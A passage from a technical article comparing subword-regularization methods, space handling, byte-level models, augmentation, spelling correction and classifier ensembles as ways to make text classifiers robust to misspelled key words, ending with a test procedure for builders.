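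Lowering the setting α makes less probable segmentations more likely to be drawn. With the toy probabilities, "help" stays a single token in 98.9% of draws at α = 1, 84.7% at α = 0.5, and 47.7% at α = 0.2. One draw per training step is enough, because the same text comes up many times.

BPE does not assign probabilities to segmentations, so *BPE-Dropout* (Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita, 2019) varies them by skipping merges at random. At each step, the tokenizer lists the merges it could apply, drops each one with probability p, and applies the highest-ranked merge left. It stops when none is left. With p = 0 this is ordinary BPE, and with p = 1 it splits words into single characters.

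With merge order A and p = 0.1, "help" starts as h/e/l/p, and two merges are available, h + e and l + p. Three things can happen:

- Both merges drop out (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). The word stays h/e/l/p.
- The merge h + e survives (0.9), which gives he/l/p. If l + p then drops out, the word stays he/l/p (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). Otherwise it becomes he/lp (0.81).
- Only l + p survives (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09), which gives h/e/lp. The merge h + e gets a fresh chance at the next step. If it drops out again, the word stays h/e/lp (0.009). Otherwise it becomes he/lp (0.081).

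The word therefore reaches he/lp with probability 0.891. The last merge, he + lp, is kept with probability 0.9, so the tokenizer returns "help" with probability 0.802 and he/lp with probability 0.089.

For WordPiece, *MaxMatch-Dropout* (Hiraoka, 2022) randomly hides vocabulary entries. At each position, the tokenizer ignores each matching entry with probability q and takes the longest of the others. In Hiraoka's example, a tokenizer that ignores "word" might split the word into w/or/d. In the calculation below, single letters are always available because Hiraoka writes that q = 1 should give single characters.

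| Segmentation of "help" | Unigram, α = 0.5 | BPE-dropout, p = 0.1 | MaxMatch-Dropout, q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| help | 84.7% | 80.2% | 90.0% |
| he / lp | 6.6% | 8.9% | 8.1% |
| he / l / p | 5.9% | 9.0% | 0.9% |
| h / e / lp | 1.5% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| h / e / l / p | 1.4% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

Under BPE-dropout, "he" appears as a piece in about 18% of the training occurrences of "help", and "lp" in about 10%, so the classifier can learn that these pieces sometimes indicate a request for help. This matters for "heelp" (he/e/lp), because two of its three pieces appeared in training as parts of "help". They are still weaker evidence than the whole word, since "lp" also occurs in "gulp" and "he" is a word of its own.

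### What varied segmentations improve

All three methods raise accuracy a little on clean text. Hiraoka trained small LSTM classifiers with each tokenizer, and fine-tuned BERT with WordPiece, on seven English tasks that included review ratings and the sentiment of tweets. These are the changes in score, in points:

| Classifier | Average change | Worst task | Best task |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, Unigram | +1.7 | +0.1 | +4.2 |
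| LSTM, BPE | +1.0 | −0.4 | +3.9 |
| LSTM, WordPiece | +1.2 | 0.0 | +2.7 |
| BERT, WordPiece | +0.4 | 0.0 | +1.3 |

BERT gains least, perhaps because its pretraining had already taught it much of what the small networks were missing. Hiraoka didn't test misspelled text.

Provilkov and colleagues tested BPE-dropout on misspelled text, though in translation rather than classification. They altered each word of the source text with a probability of 10%, by deleting, inserting or replacing one character. This lowered the scores of ordinary BPE models by 3.0 to 3.1 BLEU points, but those of models trained with BPE-dropout by only 1.7 to 2.2 points, although these had not been trained on misspellings.

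Their analysis of the embeddings suggests why. For the fragment "withdra", the nearest neighbors in the ordinary model included "aimed" and "molecules", while in the model trained with BPE-dropout they were "withdrawal", "withdraw" and similar words. Ordinary BPE rarely produces such a fragment as a separate token, so the fragment's embedding gets little training.

In more recent work, Steger and colleagues segmented the Llama model's questions at random, and it lost 29.8 points. When they fine-tuned it on randomly split tokens instead, with half as many splits as there were tokens, it lost only 0.5 points. Its accuracy on the standard segmentation was no lower than before (94.8%). Against segmentations chosen to cause errors, the best method raised accuracy from 6.1% to 69.6%.

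A typo such as "heelp" changes the string as well as its segmentation, however, and results on such changes are mixed. Steger and colleagues also pretrained a very small language model on varied segmentations and tested it on altered questions written by Altıntaş and colleagues. Its accuracy rose from 29% to 41% on slips to a neighboring key, consistent with 12 and 17 correct answers out of 41, but fell from 59% to 41% on contractions. Over the whole test, it fell slightly, from 37.5% to 36.2%. Guessing gives 25%, so results from a model this weak are little evidence of how a good classifier would perform.

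Training on varied segmentations doesn't remove the dependence either. Hiraoka and Iwakura froze classifiers that had been trained this way, and the labels they predicted still depended heavily on the segmentation.

### Is it enough to vary the segmentation in fine-tuning?

Most people building a classifier start from a published model whose pretraining used one segmentation per word. Visser, Grobler and Dunaiski (2026), in *Pretraining Language Models with Subword Regularization*, tested whether that matters. They trained BERT models from scratch on 100 megabytes to about one gigabyte of text, with and without BPE-dropout. Then they fine-tuned each model with and without BPE-dropout, ten times per task. The tasks included deciding whether one sentence follows from another and recognizing paraphrases.

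Models trained with BPE-dropout in both stages usually did best. When there was little fine-tuning data, using dropout only in fine-tuning could be worse than not using it at all. This happened with a tenth of the paraphrase data, about 4,900 pairs including many near-copies, and the disadvantage shrank with more data.

Visser and colleagues suggest that useful alternative segmentations come up too rarely. Many of the segmentations that best matched a word's meaningful parts appeared in less than 5% of draws, so they may never appear for a rare word in a small dataset. When they replaced a quarter of the eligible words with segmentations from a dictionary of word parts, the models pretrained without dropout improved by 0.4% and 0.6% on average on the two tasks. Someone with a short list of key words could try the same thing by hand, feeding the classifier several segmentations of "help" or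 "modem". Nobody in these studies tried that, and Visser and colleagues tested only clean text.

A support desk with a few hundred labeled messages would need to test dropout before relying on it. Dropout isn't always harmful, though, since Hiraoka's BERT classifiers improved when it was used only in fine-tuning.

The dropout rate needs checking too. Provilkov and colleagues found that p = 0.1 made texts about 25% longer in tokens. With the Llama 3 tokenizer, Steger and colleagues found that the same rate added less than one cut on average to a 15-word sentence, while p = 0.5 added 22. Counting the tokens is therefore more reliable than copying the rate. At high rates, Provilkov and colleagues' translation models could no longer translate normal text because they had trained almost entirely on single characters. Hiraoka found that BPE-dropout was the most sensitive of the three methods to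 its setting and Unigram sampling the least.

After training, the tokenizer goes back to its normal segmentation, so classification takes the same amount of computation as before. Training takes longer. Provilkov and colleagues needed 7% to 166% more batches, depending on the language pair.

### Giving a word the same token everywhere

Varying the segmentation doesn't change the word-boundary marker, so the "help" in ▁s/help still has a different ID from "▁help". Gow-Smith and colleagues tried treating spaces as separate tokens, which removes this difference.

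This also makes joined words easier to separate. Their standard Unigram tokenizer cut "thisisasentencethatneedstobesegmented" into this/isa/s/ent/ence/that/ne/ed/s/to/be/s/eg/ment/ed. The version with separate spaces found this/is/a/sentence/that/needs/to/be/segment/e/d.

To measure the effect on a classifier, the team pretrained a RoBERTa model on Wikipedia with each tokenizer. It then fine-tuned each model to sort complex English words, built from several parts, into two topics. One set of words came from Reddit and the other from scientific papers. GLUE, the collection of general language tasks, served as a check on ordinary text:

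| Tokenizer | GLUE | Complex words, Reddit | Complex words, papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPE, usual markers | 81.6 | 66.6 | 70.2 |
| BPE, separate spaces | 79.2 | 66.2 | 69.3 |
| BPE, spaces then deleted | 81.7 | 66.9 | 70.0 |
| Unigram, usual markers | 81.5 | 67.8 | 71.4 |
| Unigram, separate spaces | 78.4 | 68.2 | 71.6 |
| Unigram, spaces then deleted | 81.9 | 68.8 | 72.3 |

Keeping the space tokens lowers GLUE scores by two to three points. It also makes the token sequences about 60% longer, so the model is trained on less text in the same number of steps, but extra training didn't close the gap. Gow-Smith and colleagues suspect that the spaces are mostly noise to a model that could already identify where words end.

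Deleting the space tokens after segmentation avoids both problems and gives the best scores with Unigram, about one point above the usual markers on complex words. For BPE the gain is close to zero. However, the classifier's input no longer contains information about spacing. "Help desk" and "helpdesk" become the same input if both are split into "help" and "desk". This helps when someone forgets a space, but it hurts if spacing is itself a clue, as it might be in spam.

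Sharing a token also carries the same risk of false alarms as HiddenLayer's translation, because the "help" in "unhelpful" can get the key word's ID. The classifier then has to learn from the neighboring "un" that the meaning has changed. The modified Unigram tokenizer was worse at splitting off suffixes, and cut "responsiveness" into seven pieces (r/e/sp/on/s/ive/ness).

The evidence is thin, given that this change requires new pretraining. Gow-Smith and colleagues pretrained each model once, with a single vocabulary size, and didn't test typos. Wei and colleagues (2021), whom they cite, tried similar treatments of spaces in byte-level BPE, which did worse than standard byte-level BPE on a multilingual test.

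### Reading letters or bytes

A model that reads characters or bytes doesn't use subwords, so a typo can't replace a familiar subword with unfamiliar pieces. The model reads "help" as h/e/l/p and "heelp" as h/e/e/l/p, which keeps the original four units in order and adds one. A wrong letter changes one unit, and an extra letter at the start adds one without changing the others. Byte-level BPE, as in RoBERTa, doesn't have this property, because the network receives only the merged tokens.

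ByT5 and RETVec showed the benefit in the comparisons described earlier. But ByT5 produces longer sequences. In the training runs of Altıntaş and colleagues, it needed about 4.7 times as many tokens as Gemma-2's tokenizer for the same amount of text. Part of the work in a standard encoder is comparing every token with every other one, so that part grows with the square of the length, here by a factor of about 22.

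Text split into bytes also reaches a model's input limit sooner. At the rates measured for English, 512 tokens hold about 430 words with XGLM's tokenizer but only about 115 with ByT5's, which is enough for a support request but not for a long complaint.

RETVec avoids this because it uses only one vector per word, but it doesn't suit classifiers built on large language models. Those classifiers need a language model pretrained on bytes, and few are available.

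### Training on misspelled text

Data augmentation adds copies of some training messages with typing errors inserted and the labels unchanged. Unlike varied segmentation, which splits the same spelling in different ways, this method changes the spelling and lets the tokenizer split the result as it will once the classifier is deployed. The classifier therefore trains on the fragments that real typos produce.

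Training on misspelled text assumes that the errors in training resemble those in use. "Help" has 233 different misspellings that contain a single error: 4 with a letter missing, 100 with a wrong letter, 126 with an extra letter and 3 with two neighboring letters swapped. A classifier can't memorize every misspelling of every word, but it doesn't need to, because many of them share pieces such as "he" and "lp". However, a new kind of error may produce pieces that none of the training errors produced. For example, a classifier trained only on swapped letters probably won't handle missing spaces well.

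Altering words can also make a message's label wrong, because some of the 233 strings are ordinary words, such as "held", "kelp" and "yelp". If a program turns "I need help" into "I need kelp" and keeps the label, the classifier learns to treat a request for seaweed as a request for support. Such copies do little damage when the message is long, because the other words still fit the label, but in a two-word message the label is simply wrong. A builder can avoid most of these errors by discarding altered words that appear in a dictionary.

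This kind of training may also do little against deliberate attacks, as RETVec's results with BERT-Mini suggest.

### Correcting the spelling first

A spelling corrector changes the text before the tokenizer splits it, as normalization does for styled letters. If it turns "heelp" back into "help", all three algorithms return the familiar token, and the classifier needs no retraining. Of the remedies here, only spelling correction restores the original token ID of a word with an error in the middle.

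A corrector has to guess which word the writer meant. "Shelp" is one letter away from both "help" and "shelf", and a furniture shop gets messages about both. A human reader can usually tell which was meant from the rest of the message, but a corrector that only looks for the nearest dictionary word has to pick one without that context, perhaps by choosing the more common word.

A dictionary-based spelling corrector misses typos that are themselves real words, such as "kelp" for "help" in "I need kelp". It can also change words that were correct, such as product names, surnames or words in another language. If the changed word was key to the classification, the corrector causes a false negative in a message the classifier would have handled well. A list of protected terms prevents this only for the terms the builder thinks to include.

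A corrector can also increase false alarms, since it may turn an unusual harmless word into a key word. The builder should therefore test the corrector and classifier together, on both clean and misspelled messages.

### Asking several classifiers

Different tokenizers sometimes break different words, so a classifier that uses one tokenizer may catch messages that a classifier using another misses. Suppose one classifier misses 20 of 100 misspelled complaints and the other misses 10. If their errors were independent, only 2 complaints would get past both, and a system that flags a message when either classifier does would catch the other 98.

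The classifiers' errors are correlated, because an edit in the middle of a key word destroys its token under all three rules. If 8 of the 100 messages have such an edit and both classifiers miss them, the combined system misses at least 8, four times the estimate. In the toy example, adding the WordPiece classifier to the Unigram one would not help, because Unigram misses only "heelp" and WordPiece misses it too. Adding a byte-level classifier or one run on corrected text would be more useful.

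Flagging a message when either classifier flags it also increases false alarms. If each classifier wrongly flags 100 of 10,000 harmless messages, the pair may wrongly flag up to 200. Requiring both to flag a message reduces false alarms but could raise the missed complaints to as many as 30 of 100. Averaging the two scores gives results in between, provided the scores are on the same scale.

A cheaper variant asks one classifier about several segmentations of the same text. Kudo did this in translation, where the system translated each of the most probable segmentations and kept the translation with the best score. In the case where "help" has a probability of only 0.0005, the three most probable cuts of "shelp" are:

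| Segmentation | Probability | Toy classifier's score |
|---|---|---|
| she / lp | 0.00004 | 0.1 |
| she / l / p | 0.000032 | 0.1 |
| s / help | 0.000025 | 2.0 |

The intact word appears in third place. Averaging the scores gives 0.73, which is below the threshold of 1, so the classifier still misses the message. Taking the highest score would flag it, but would also give every harmless message three chances of a false alarm and triple the computation.

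### A test for builders

None of the studies of varied segmentations above measured how a classifier's labels change when someone misspells a key word. A builder can measure this in a few hours, using the kind of messages the classifier handles.

1. Collect about 400 messages that belong to the class and 400 that don't. Include harmless messages with words that resemble or contain a key word, such as "yelp" and "unhelpful".
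2. Mark one word in each message by hand. In the class, this is the key word. In the others, it is a word of similar length.
3. Make three copies of each message, with one random extra letter before the marked word, inside it or after it. Inserting a letter every time ensures that only the position varies. Missing and swapped letters can follow in a second round.
4. Have a person check that the meaning has survived, and replace any copy in which the edit made a different word.
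5. Give the same copies to every classifier, with its threshold fixed in advance. Record each label, and whether the marked word's original token is still in the segmentation.
6. Count false negatives and false positives separately for each position and each tokenizer, with the unedited messages as a baseline.

The result might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Position of the extra letter | WordPiece: missed, of 400 | WordPiece: false alarms, of 400 | Unigram: missed, of 400 | Unigram: false alarms, of 400 |
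|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 20 | 8 | 24 | 6 |
| Before the word | 92 | 10 | 40 | 9 |
| Inside the word | 110 | 12 | 112 | 10 |
| After the word | 48 | 9 | 44 | 8 |

A single average over the three positions would show Unigram ahead but hide that its lead comes almost entirely from letters before the word. The record of surviving tokens can help check whether segmentation is the main cause of the WordPiece classifier's errors. If the classifier misses just as many messages when the key word's token survives as when it doesn't, segmentation isn't the main cause.

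With 400 messages, a miss rate of 10% has a margin of error of about three percentage points. Because both classifiers get the same messages, a more sensitive comparison counts only those on which they disagree. Suppose that, with the letter before the word, 60 messages defeat only WordPiece and 8 defeat only Unigram. McNemar's test, which Hiraoka also used, gives

(60 − 8)² / (60 + 8) ≈ 39.8,

far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. If 14 and 10 messages made up the difference after the word, the result would be 0.67, which is no evidence of a difference at all.

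Keeping only messages that the classifiers label correctly before the edit isolates the effect of the edit, but it removes many of the borderline messages, whose labels change most easily. Altıntaş and colleagues selected their questions in a similar way, keeping those that more than 70% of their models answered correctly. A builder who filters messages this way should also report results for the full set.

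Running the same test before and after adding dropout or a spelling corrector shows which positions improved and whether false alarms rose. The builder should retrain each version several times to separate the effect of the change from chance variation in training.

Random letter edits simulate accidental errors, but not an opponent who can try again. If one random edit changes a message's label with a probability of 10%, the probability that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 65%. A filter that faces deliberate evasion therefore needs a separate test by people who know its defenses.
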